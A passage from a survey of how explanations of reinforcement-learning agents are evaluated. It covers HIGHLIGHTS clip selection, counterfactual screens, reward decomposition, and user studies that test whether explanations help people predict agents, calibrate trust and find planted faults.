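Choosing steps at random gave 86 per cent of the mask's improvement in Hopper and 94 per cent in Walker2d, so most of the gain in these two tasks came from extra training and more varied starting points rather than the explanation. In driving, random steps gave only 21 per cent, and in network defence they made the agent worse. Using the mask to choose steps therefore seems to matter in some tasks but hardly at all in others, which a comparison without random steps would not have shown.

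### Choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS

A person who wants to get to know an agent may prefer a short video to an analysis of one game. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select clips for such a video by the spread of the agent's Q-values:

importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same as VIPER's weight, so square 2 of the corridor again scores 5 and square 3 scores 1.9.

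In the experiments, the algorithm ran an agent through 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 steps. Each clip contains an important state, some of the steps leading up to it and ten steps after it. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the summary, the new clip replaces that state's clip. This could fill a summary with five similar escapes from ghosts, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces only that one.

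Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS as a source for their value-max baseline, but value-max ranks states by expected return, while HIGHLIGHTS ranks them by the spread of their Q-values. In the corridor, value-max would rank square 3 first because its value is 10, but HIGHLIGHTS would choose square 2. Value-max's poor result in Pong is therefore not evidence against HIGHLIGHTS. LazyMDP is closer to HIGHLIGHTS because it subtracts the average Q-value from the highest.

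A single terrible action can dominate the spread. Suppose a car on an empty motorway has three sensible actions worth 10 each and can also swerve into a barrier, which is worth −50. The spread is 60, although the choice between the sensible actions makes no difference. At a junction where one exit is worth 10 and three others are worth 2, the spread is only 8. For its baseline summaries, *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead subtracts the second-highest Q-value from the highest, which would give 0 on the motorway and 8 at the junction. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to the number of available actions.

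Every clip shows real behaviour, but viewers can still misjudge how the agent usually plays. If the 50 games lasted 1,000 steps each, five clips would show 0.4 per cent of the play. An agent that escapes ghosts skilfully but otherwise wanders without eating would look much better in the summary than in a normal game. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes HIGHLIGHTS clips as representative of an agent's best performance, but Amir and Amir intended them to show important situations whether or not the agent handled them well.

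The selection also depends on what the agent has learned. An agent that hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous may give all its actions there similar Q-values, so HIGHLIGHTS will leave the situation out. Adding a few random clips and the average return would give viewers a better idea of normal play, though they could still miss rare blind spots.

For agents without Q-values, researchers can estimate the value of each step by letting the agent finish the episode from there, but this takes a lot of computation. *ATLaS* (2025), a study of language-model agents, calculates that 2,000 episodes of 25 steps would need at least 650,000 model calls, even if the agent finishes each episode only once from every step. With so few attempts, the estimates often jump from 0 to 1, so only a few steps appear critical.

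### Changing the state until the action changes

A counterfactual state is an altered situation in which the agent would act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pac-Man in which the agent doesn't take the shortest route to a pill. It might be avoiding a ghost, or it might not have found the route. When the ghost is removed from the picture, the agent takes the route, which suggests it was avoiding the ghost.

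Evaluators commonly measure four properties of such states:

- **Validity** is the share of altered states in which the agent takes the intended action.
- **Closeness** measures the total change, for example the average change in brightness per pixel.
- **Sparsity** measures how few pixels or features change.
- **Plausibility** is how much the result resembles a real state.

A method can do well on some of these properties and fail on others. Suppose the faulty corridor robot sees a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The lit lamp fills 100 of those pixels, and we want a picture that makes the robot go left.

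| Altered picture | Robot goes left? | Average change per pixel | Pixels changed | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Lamp switched off, from 255 to 0 | Yes | 2.55 | 1% | Yes |
| Faint noise that happens to confuse the network | Yes | 1 | 100% | No |

The unchanged picture gets a perfect score on every measure except validity. Evaluators should therefore calculate the other scores only for valid pictures. Otherwise, a method that often fails to change the action will look good. The noise scores better on closeness than the dark lamp, but an engineer learns nothing about the lamp from it.

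Huber and colleagues treat altering a game screen as image translation, like turning horses into zebras in photographs. They sort screens by the action the agent chose, then train a generator to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. The generator learns to produce screens that look real and that a second network assigns to the intended action. It must also learn to turn the altered screen back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

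The second network only approximates the agent, so the evaluator still has to run the agent itself on each altered screen. In tests on Pac-Man and Space Invaders, the new method scored better on several computed measures than Olson and colleagues' method, the only earlier one for agents with visual input. Huber and colleagues found that the earlier method often failed to produce the intended action. They attribute this to its training, which encourages the change of action only indirectly.

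Validity applies to the altered screen as a whole. If the generator removes a ghost and also moves two pellets, a valid result doesn't show which change affected the agent's action. An evaluator can find out by undoing the changes one at a time and running the agent again. Even if removing the ghost alone changes the action, this shows only that the action depends on the ghost, not that the agent is "afraid" of it.

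### Could the altered state happen?

A screen can look real and still be impossible in the game. Pac-Man eats pellets by moving over them, so a corridor he has never entered can't be missing a pellet. The Pac-Man agent sees four successive frames, so the movement between them must also be possible. A ghost that appears in different parts of the maze in successive frames would have to jump through walls.

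A state may also be possible without being reachable from the present one. "The agent would have turned left if the ghost were here" can be a good explanation even if the ghost couldn't get there within the next few moves. But if a player wants to know how to make the agent turn left, the explanation has to describe something the player can bring about. An evaluator could check this by searching for a sequence of legal moves that leads to the altered state from the original one, or from a few moves before it. In games that involve chance, the evaluator would also need to estimate how likely that sequence is to reach the altered state.

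RACCER, a 2023 method, tries to address this by searching for "reachable and certain" counterfactuals. A simpler approach is to edit the game's internal state, as Atrey and colleagues did with Toybox. This avoids screens the game could not draw, but ordinary play might still never lead to the edited state.

Whether the agent must be able to reach an altered state depends on the claim being tested. An engineer looking for the corridor robot's fault needs to see the state with the lamp off, even though the robot can't switch it off. The lamp was always lit in the training runs, so requiring altered states to resemble those runs would rule out this example. Favoring altered states with high plausibility scores can therefore miss faults that appear only in new conditions.

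### Splitting the Q-value by reward

Reward decomposition shows how much each type of reward contributes to an action's Q-value. Before training, the designer divides the reward into parts that mean something to people, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part:

R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + …

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose the corridor robot also pays 1 point of energy for each move. With γ = 0.9, its Q-values on square 2 are:

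| Action | Prize | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9 | −1.9 | 7.1 |
| Left | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Advantage of going right | 5 | −0.9 | 4.1 |

The robot goes right because the better prize outweighs the extra energy. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), earlier researchers had split rewards to make learning more efficient, and in 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed using the parts as explanations. Qing and colleagues note that these explanations mainly compare pairs of actions, as the bottom row of the table does.

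The parts of the true Q-value add up to the whole because splitting the rewards by type doesn't change their total. This holds only if every part assumes the same policy. Suppose we ignore energy and count the small and large prizes as separate rewards. If the robot goes right from square 2 and keeps going, the small prize contributes 0 and the large prize 9. If we instead calculate the small prize's part as though the robot would turn round to collect it, that part becomes 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and the sum becomes 12.24, although no route can earn both prizes.

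If the agent chooses actions by adding up the parts of the Q-value it has learned, the explanation also shows the numbers it used. A chart fitted afterwards to an existing network lacks this strong form of fidelity, because its parts would add up to its own estimate of the Q-value, which might differ from the network's.

However, the learned parts can be wrong even when their sum is right. Suppose the robot learns a prize value of 12 and an energy value of −4.9 for going right. The total is still 7.1, so its behaviour and return are unchanged, but the chart overstates the energy penalty by 3 points. In the developers' test of the 2022 method, set in a driving environment, an agent with separate rewards learned about as well as one without them. This suggests that separating the rewards does little harm to performance, but the test can't detect errors that cancel out.

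A better test would compare each part with the rewards that follow. Starting from square 2, an evaluator could make the robot go right, then let it follow its policy and add up the discounted prize and energy separately. In a game of chance, the evaluator would average many runs. The evaluator would also need to test going left, since an agent that rarely tries an action has little data to learn its value from.

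Later methods divide the reward estimate in other ways or add further explanations. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) divides it by when the rewards should arrive. For the robot going right, this would separate the immediate energy penalty from the prize one move later. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) extends the idea from toy examples and Atari games to a grasping robot arm and a landing task for a flying agent. It turns the parts into pictures and sentences built from templates, so an error in a learned value can produce a fluent but false explanation.

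Even when the estimate for each part of the reward is accurate, it doesn't show which inputs the agent used. With the lamp lit, both corridor networks could correctly attribute a value of 9 to the large prize, although one of them goes the wrong way in the dark. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a mask to each part of the reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, separate masks highlight ghosts, energy pills and dots. Such masks might show that a network depends on the lamp, but an evaluator would have to test them like any other saliency map.

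## Asking people to predict the agent and to rate its explanations

Researchers usually test whether people learn from an explanation by asking volunteers to rate it, to predict what the agent will do, or both.

### Rating satisfaction and trust

Many rating questions in XRL studies come from two questionnaires in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The first measures satisfaction, defined as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. People rate eight statements from 1 to 5, for example that they understand how the system works, that the explanation has enough detail, and that it lets them judge when to trust the system. The second measures trust in the system itself, with statements such as "I am wary of the [tool]", and suits people who have used the system for a while.

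The satisfaction score measures how satisfied people feel with an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues expect satisfying explanations to improve people's understanding and, through it, their performance, but they present this as a hypothesis and don't test it when validating the scale. They had 35 researchers and engineers judge whether each statement on the scale was relevant to satisfaction. Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors.

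The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that fell just short of significance (p < 0.08). The published scale goes up to only 40, so the volunteers apparently used a different version. Even a significant difference would have shown only that people can tell a careful explanation from a deliberately poor one.

Trust ratings are harder to interpret because more trust isn't always better. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish justified from unjustified trust, and *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified. If the corridor robot goes the wrong way when the lamp is dark, a good explanation should make people trust it less. A researcher who counted every rise in trust as a success would prefer an explanation that hid the fault to one that revealed it. A better test would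 include a sound agent and a faulty one, and check whether the explanations lead people to trust the sound one more.

### Four kinds of prediction

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation. Their catalogue includes four prediction tasks, which they illustrate with the example of a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons.

| Task | Example | What a good score supports | Main difficulty |
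|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will the soldier move north, south, east or west, or attack? | People can anticipate the agent's actions in similar situations | Sometimes easy to guess, and says little about long-term behaviour |
| Goal | Is it trying to protect the farmer, kill skeletons or die quickly? | People know what the agent is trying to achieve | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
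| Sub-goal | Is it about to cross the nearest bridge or go to the skeletons' cave? | People can follow the agent's plan over the next few moves | There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Changed state | Which change would make it act differently, such as removing the nearest skeleton? | People know what the action depends on | Finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computation |

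Researchers can find the right answers to questions about next actions and changed states by running the agent. For questions about goals, they use the reward the agent was trained on, which assumes that it learned to pursue that reward. That assumption can be wrong, as it was for the SYMPOL agent that got stuck when its developers moved the goal. For sub-goals, researchers may have to label the states by hand.

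Gyevnar and Towers also suggest timing people's answers. Times are easy to collect but noisy, and a quick answer may be a careless one.

### What a prediction score needs beside it

Some predictions are easy to make without an explanation, as with the corridor robot, so Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets none.

In an early study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer and colleagues tested saliency maps that highlight whole objects in Pac-Man. People could match the maps to the right game scenes fairly well, which suggests that the maps made sense to them. But people who saw the maps were no better at predicting the agent's behaviour than people who saw ordinary screenshots. Without the screenshot group, the researchers might have attributed every correct prediction to the maps.

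Prediction accuracy also has to be compared with chance. With four options, random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time, but always naming the most common action can do much better, as it can with agreement scores for copied policies. Researchers can prevent this by making each option correct equally often.

They also need states in which the answer isn't obvious, such as one with a dark lamp in the corridor, where people who know about the fault will answer differently from people who don't.

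Finally, the explanation must not contain the answer to the test question. Gyevnar and Towers point out that a next-action test can't be used to evaluate explanations that name the next action, although naming it may be useful in practice. A goal test can't be used for full descriptions of the goal, and a changed-state test is unsuitable for many counterfactual explanations because the explanation is a correct answer. One solution is to explain the agent's behaviour in some states and test people on others.

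### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used this solution in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, testing 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. In a simple strategy game, an agent had to attack one of four areas of the map at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing how much each type of reward contributed to the Q-values, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

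People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did significantly better than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Some of the benefit of the bars may have come from the tutorial, which described them as predictions of the agent's future score. Participants earned a quarter of the basic marks for saying that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this objective had seen the bars.

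Another finding is harder to explain in this way. Eight participants noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen the reward bars. This was a real flaw in the agent's estimates, left over from training, when its random moves had sometimes hit friendly units. Roughly half the participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight had seen them would be about 1 in 256.

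The prediction results were much less clear. At four decision points, at least 75 per cent of the people without explanations were right, so explanations could add little. At others, where the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, no group did better than guessing. At three more, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. People with both also took a lot of time, and exceeded the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

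Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over such different situations cancels out real effects. That is plausible, but with 14 decision points and about 31 people per group, some striking patterns will appear by chance. The safer conclusion is that explanations can help people describe an agent without reliably helping them predict it. For example, someone may know that an agent values its allies' safety without knowing whether it values the points for destroying a tank more.

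### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) did find that explanations helped people predict the agent. They recruited 120 people online to watch an agent play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. Participants could ask why the agent took one action or didn't take another. Those who asked why it hadn't built a barracks were told that it preferred to build supply depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

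These explanations rely on a diagram of the game's causes and effects that the researchers specify by hand. The method learns the strength of each link while the agent trains. One group of 30 got causal explanations, another got a more detailed version, a third got explanations that only named relevant variables, and the last got no explanations.

Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They earned two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

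| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |

The right-hand column comes from a second analysis in which "I don't know" earned no points. This was a sensible check because someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 under the original scoring, almost as much as the average person without explanations. The scores barely changed, which means few people can have given that answer.

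Causal explanations led to about 1.2 more correct predictions out of 8 than no explanation (p = 0.006). The detailed version did not differ significantly from no explanation (p = 0.097).

People who got causal explanations predicted the agent better than the other groups, but did not rate their own understanding significantly higher. They did find the explanations more complete, detailed and satisfying than the ones that only named relevant variables. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not be a trustworthy player, in which case people were right not to trust it more.

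It is less clear what the participants understood, because the diagram describes how StarCraft works and could have helped them predict any sensible player. A test with two agents that play differently would show whether the explanations also taught them what was particular to this agent.

### Choosing clips and adding detail

A 2021 study, described in Huber's (2024) thesis *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three Pac-Man agents: one trained on the normal rewards, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one given an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. The researchers recruited 133 people online and showed them short clips of each agent. Some people saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method for selecting important moments, and others saw random clips. Half of each group also saw saliency maps overlaid on the clips.

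For each of the three possible pairs of agents, participants chose which one should play on their behalf. They also named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, earning points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones.

| Average result | Random clips | Random clips, saliency maps | HIGHLIGHTS | HIGHLIGHTS, saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices out of 3 | 1.63 | 1.95 | 2.10 | 2.13 |
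| Score for naming objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Satisfaction after naming objects (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Random clips are a good baseline because everyone watches the agents play, so any difference must come from the choice of clips. People who saw only random clips hardly beat guessing, which would give 1.5 correct choices. People who saw only HIGHLIGHTS clips did significantly better on both tasks.

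Saliency maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. With random clips, they seem to have made people worse at naming the important objects. Huber reports a p-value of 0.965 for this comparison, which implies a one-sided test for improvement. A one-sided test for harm would have given about 0.035. With so many comparisons, this is only weak evidence that extra explanations can do harm.

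Few participants mentioned the saliency maps when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when the highlighting covered many areas, because it seemed to consider more information, although the agent hadn't yet learned what was important. Huber also thinks the maps were hard to follow in moving video.

Asking participants which agent is better also requires a clear criterion. In the 2021 study, the correct answer was the agent with the higher average game score. In a later study of counterfactual images, Huber and colleagues also measured survival. Their agent that avoided ghosts survived for 6,490 steps on average, about nine times as long as the other two, but had the lowest score. A participant who prefers a cautious player may understand such agents perfectly and still give an answer that is marked wrong.

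In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. They analysed answers from 127 people for a driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent between them.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped significantly only in Pac-Man, and only when people had no reward bars.

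The task was unusually easy with the bars, however, because they show how much each reward contributes and participants were asked which reward matters more. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation may have suited the task too well. The Pac-Man test is also somewhat circular, because the researchers had determined the agents' preferences partly by looking at the same Q-values that the bars show. A participant could therefore agree with the researchers even if the Q-values gave a misleading picture of what the agent did. The groups with bars also saw still images, while the others saw videos, so the format may have contributed to the difference.

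Septon and colleagues think that combining the two methods helped when an agent's preferences were close. They give two examples:

| Share of correct answers | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS | Random moments, reward bars | HIGHLIGHTS, reward bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver that slightly prefers speeding up to changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pac-Man agent that slightly prefers blue ghosts to normal pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

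With three possible answers, guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. The combination looks helpful for the driver, but no group beat guessing in the Pac-Man example.

The ratings hardly reflected the benefit of the bars. In the driving game, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, the three groups with some form of explanation gave average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.93 for the group that saw random moments.

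### Which goal is Ms. Pac-Man pursuing?

In October 2025, Towers, Du and colleagues published *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill or ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step alive.
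- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step alive.

They then recruited 100 people online. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods. Each question showed a scene from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and the participant picked that agent's goal from the list. Participants rated their confidence after each answer. After finishing each method's questions, they rated how easy the method had made it to identify the goal and how well it had helped them understand the goal.

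| Method | What people saw | Correct goals | Ease (1 to 5) | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| TRD summarisation | A text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Optimal action description | A sentence giving the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
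| SARFA | A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Random guessing would give 25 per cent. The best participant identified 9 of the 16 goals and the worst identified only one.

TRD summarisation's modest success, 34.9 per cent overall, comes mostly from a single goal. People identified "lose a life" 50.5 per cent of the time, but averaged only about 30 per cent on the other three goals. Towers and colleagues explain that "lose a life" is the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs alone. Many participants must have missed even this clue, because someone who used only the minus signs and guessed among the other three goals would average 50 per cent overall.

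The sentence about the next action has a similar peak, at 46.5 per cent for "survive", probably because people favoured this answer. They chose it in 144 of 400 cases (36 per cent), so they would often have been right about the survival agent without learning anything from the explanation. Only the videos gave results clearly above chance for every goal, from 40.5 per cent for eating dots to 69.3 per cent for eating energy pills and ghosts.

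With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For instance, when the agent's goal was to lose a life, people most often thought it was eating dots. They may have assumed that the agent was pursuing the highlighted objects.

The study had no group without explanations. This matters less than usual for overall accuracy, because the researchers paired each of their 20 scenes with all four agents equally often. Someone who saw only the scenes would therefore average 25 per cent, whatever they guessed. But such a group would have shown how confident people are without explanations. It would also have shown which goals people favour by default, which we need to know before interpreting the results for single goals.

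A group that saw random videos of the agents would also have been useful. Watching an agent chase ghosts is a strong clue to its goal, so it is unclear how much of the 53 per cent comes from the method's choice of a similar situation and how much from seeing the agent play at all.

People were often confident in wrong answers. With the sentence about the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only about 28 per cent of those were correct. The very confident answers had the lowest accuracy, 20.8 per cent, though small numbers could explain the difference. With SARFA, people were confident or very confident in 188 answers, of which about 24 per cent were correct.

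Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses of their own study. There were only four questions per method and no attention checks after the introduction, and the agents made moves that didn't suit their goals. Some participants also found the task or the explanations confusing, so better instructions might raise the scores, particularly for TRD summarisation, which participants found the hardest to understand.

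Researchers have since used a similar test for language models. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 20 people looked at sets of four model responses and chose which of four descriptions best matched the objective behind them. Half of the 400 judgements used examples picked by the new method and half used random examples, the kind of comparison the Ms. Pac-Man videos lacked. However, the test used to compare the results with chance treats all 400 judgements as independent, although each person made about 20.

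### Are ratings worth collecting?

Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's accuracy and their ratings of ease or understanding for most of the explanations. They conclude that researchers shouldn't use ratings to judge whether an explanation works. Comparisons between methods support this most clearly. People rated their understanding almost equally for the videos (3.56) and the sentence about the next action (3.50), although they identified nearly twice as many goals with the videos. They rated TRD summarisation lowest but had the second-highest accuracy with it.

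The lack of correlation between individuals is weaker evidence. Each person answered only four questions per method, and most methods left people close to guessing, so differences in their scores were largely luck, which no rating could have predicted. People did learn something from the videos, and there accuracy rose from 31 per cent for unconfident answers to 60 per cent for very confident ones. Four of the five very unconfident answers were also correct, but five is too few to matter. Confidence may therefore be informative when an explanation works, but a researcher who collected only ratings could not tell whether the explanation had worked.

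Experiments with deliberately empty explanations test ratings more directly. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits in various scenarios. This is not a reinforcement-learning task, but the problem with ratings is the same. During practice, one group got useful explanations, another got explanations with no new information, and a third got no explanations.

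In the test that followed, people who had received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had received empty ones (p = 0.0025), but both groups were equally satisfied with their explanations. People who had received useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses than people who had received none (p = 0.036), but their errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073). *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also found that useful explanations improved performance, while survey ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

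People may also feel that they understand an explanation until they have to use it. Shymanski and colleagues describe earlier work by Chromik and others, in which participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test. Ratings can therefore depend on whether researchers ask for them before or after a test. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings may depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who answers them.

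Defenders of ratings can reply that acceptance and preference also matter, because an explanation can't help people who refuse to read it. Hoffman and colleagues recall that the developers of early medical expert systems added explanations because doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. They suggest that the most direct test of an explainable system may be how easily people can be persuaded to adopt it. TRD summarisation's low ratings are a useful sign to its developers that people may give up on it before they learn to read the charts.

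Ratings are worth collecting, but they aren't evidence that people understand the agent. A satisfaction score is evidence that people like an explanation or feel they understand the agent. A trust score is evidence of their attitude to the agent, and researchers need to know how reliable the agent is before they can call a change in trust an improvement. Actual adoption is stronger evidence of acceptance than either score, although people can adopt a system that misleads them.

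Ratings are more useful when researchers also collect predictions. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. The Ms. Pac-Man study shows why this is useful. An explanation that leaves people confident in wrong predictions could lead an engineer to approve a faulty agent, whereas one that leaves them wrong but unsure may only waste their time.

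### When a correct prediction is not enough

A good prediction score supports a claim about understanding only for the kind of situation tested. It also doesn't establish the explanation's fidelity, since people told only that the corridor robot wants the larger prize will predict its moves perfectly until the lamp goes dark.

Predicting an agent well also doesn't guarantee working well with it. Shymanski and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and others, who found that neither ratings nor tests of people's understanding predicted well how much explanations improved the performance of human-AI teams.

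## Finding faults, repairing agents and working with them

Engineers use explanations to find and fix an agent's faults, and people who work alongside an agent use them to get more done with it. Researchers can test explanations directly on these tasks. When they test fault-finding, they usually plant the fault themselves so they know the right answer.

### Three Frogger agents

Sequeira and Gervasio, in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then jump across a river on floating logs to reach lily pads. They tuned the first agent to play well. The second can see cars from far away, which makes it overcautious on the road. The third loses 10,000 points if it dies in the river, twice what it earns for reaching a lily pad, so it never tries to cross. Over 2,000 test games, they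 performed as follows:

| Agent | Average level reached | Deaths in the river | Deaths by car | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| Long-sighted | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Heavy river penalty | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

Sequeira and Gervasio then made 11 kinds of video summary for each agent. Some showed the situations the agent valued most or least, others showed common or rare situations, and several mixed two or more types. They analysed answers from 77 people, who each saw six kinds of summary and said where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was.

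No summary gave people a correct picture of all three agents. Clips of the least valued situations made the well-tuned agent look worse than it was. When people judged where the long-sighted agent spent its time, their error ranged from 0.04 to 0.77 depending on the summary, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. A mixture of common and rare situations worked well for judging where the first two agents needed practice. People were least confident when the summary had one clip of every type, and their answers were often wrong.

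People thought the agent with the river penalty needed practice everywhere, whichever summary they saw. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that its behaviour was too monotonous for the summaries to capture anything distinctive. Their scoring is also a problem, because they judged where an agent needed practice by counting its deaths in each region. This agent never entered the river, so it never died there. Anyone who said it needed to learn to jump onto logs, which Sequeira and Gervasio themselves call its main difficulty, would have been scored as less accurate.

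The study also had no group that watched randomly chosen clips, so it can rank the summaries but can't show that any of them is better than ordinary footage. Participants only had to say where an agent struggled. An engineer would also need to know the cause, which here was a badly chosen penalty.

### An agent that can't see its own ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) asked people to identify the cause of a fault. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at approaching aliens from behind barriers. They hid the ship from one agent by masking that part of the screen, but that agent still scored about as well as the other.

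The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. They first watched a video of each agent, then said which one had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next, they studied 20 screenshots with explanations. For half the participants, the explanations were altered screens, generated by a neural network, in which the agent was supposed to act differently. For the other half, they were real screens in which the agent had acted differently, chosen from 25 million recorded screens for their similarity to the original. Participants ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. After the software added up their ticks for each agent, they answered the first two questions again.

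| Answer | Generated screens, before | Generated screens, after | Real screens, before | Real screens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the faulty agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Chose the sound agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Among the 30 people who saw the generated screens, the share of correct answers rose from 57 to 90 per cent. Some of that rise could have come from having more time to think, although the other group also had a second attempt and did slightly worse on it. The best evidence that the generated screens helped is therefore the difference between the groups at the end, 27 correct answers against 14. The screens also helped people find the cause, since nobody in that group had named the right object before seeing them and 60 per cent did afterwards.

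The paper also says that both kinds of explanation made people significantly more successful, which can't be right for the real screens. The reported p-value for those screens, 0.0009, seems to come from a test that detects any change in the answers, and the main change was that more people said they couldn't tell. For the generated screens, a test suited to before-and-after answers gives a p-value of about 0.02 at most, so that improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

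The generated screens revealed the fault because the faulty agent's ship never moved in them. The real screens often differed from the original in many ways, and sometimes the ship had moved too, which hid the fault. In a separate test, people rated the generated screens less realistic than real ones, at 4.00 against 4.97 out of 6. For this task, changing only a few things seems to have mattered more than perfect realism. Huber and colleagues later tried their own method and the 2021 method on a Space Invaders agent with this fault, and neither moved the ship in the examples they show.

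The task was easier than a real inspection in two ways. Participants knew that one of the two agents had a faulty sensor, and they had only four possible causes to choose from. Olson and colleagues also knew which agent was faulty when they prepared the explanations, and for that agent they doubled the setting they used for most others to make the changes easy to see. An engineer checking an unknown agent would have to choose this setting without knowing whether the agent was faulty.

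### Searching for a trigger

In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) present ASQ-IT, a system that lets people choose which clips of an agent they see. The user describes a clip with drop-down menus, for example one in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The software turns the description into a logical formula and searches recordings of the agent for clips that satisfy it.

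In a test of ASQ-IT, 13 graduate students had to work out what made a simulated car start trying to crash into other cars. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five browsed 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS.

After a practice task with a different fault, all participants watched the same two clips of the crashing car and wrote down possible triggers. They then used their system to check these ideas and gave a final answer. Answers earned up to 3 points.

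| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among the first ideas | 2 | 4 |
| Average score for the first ideas | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score for the final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |

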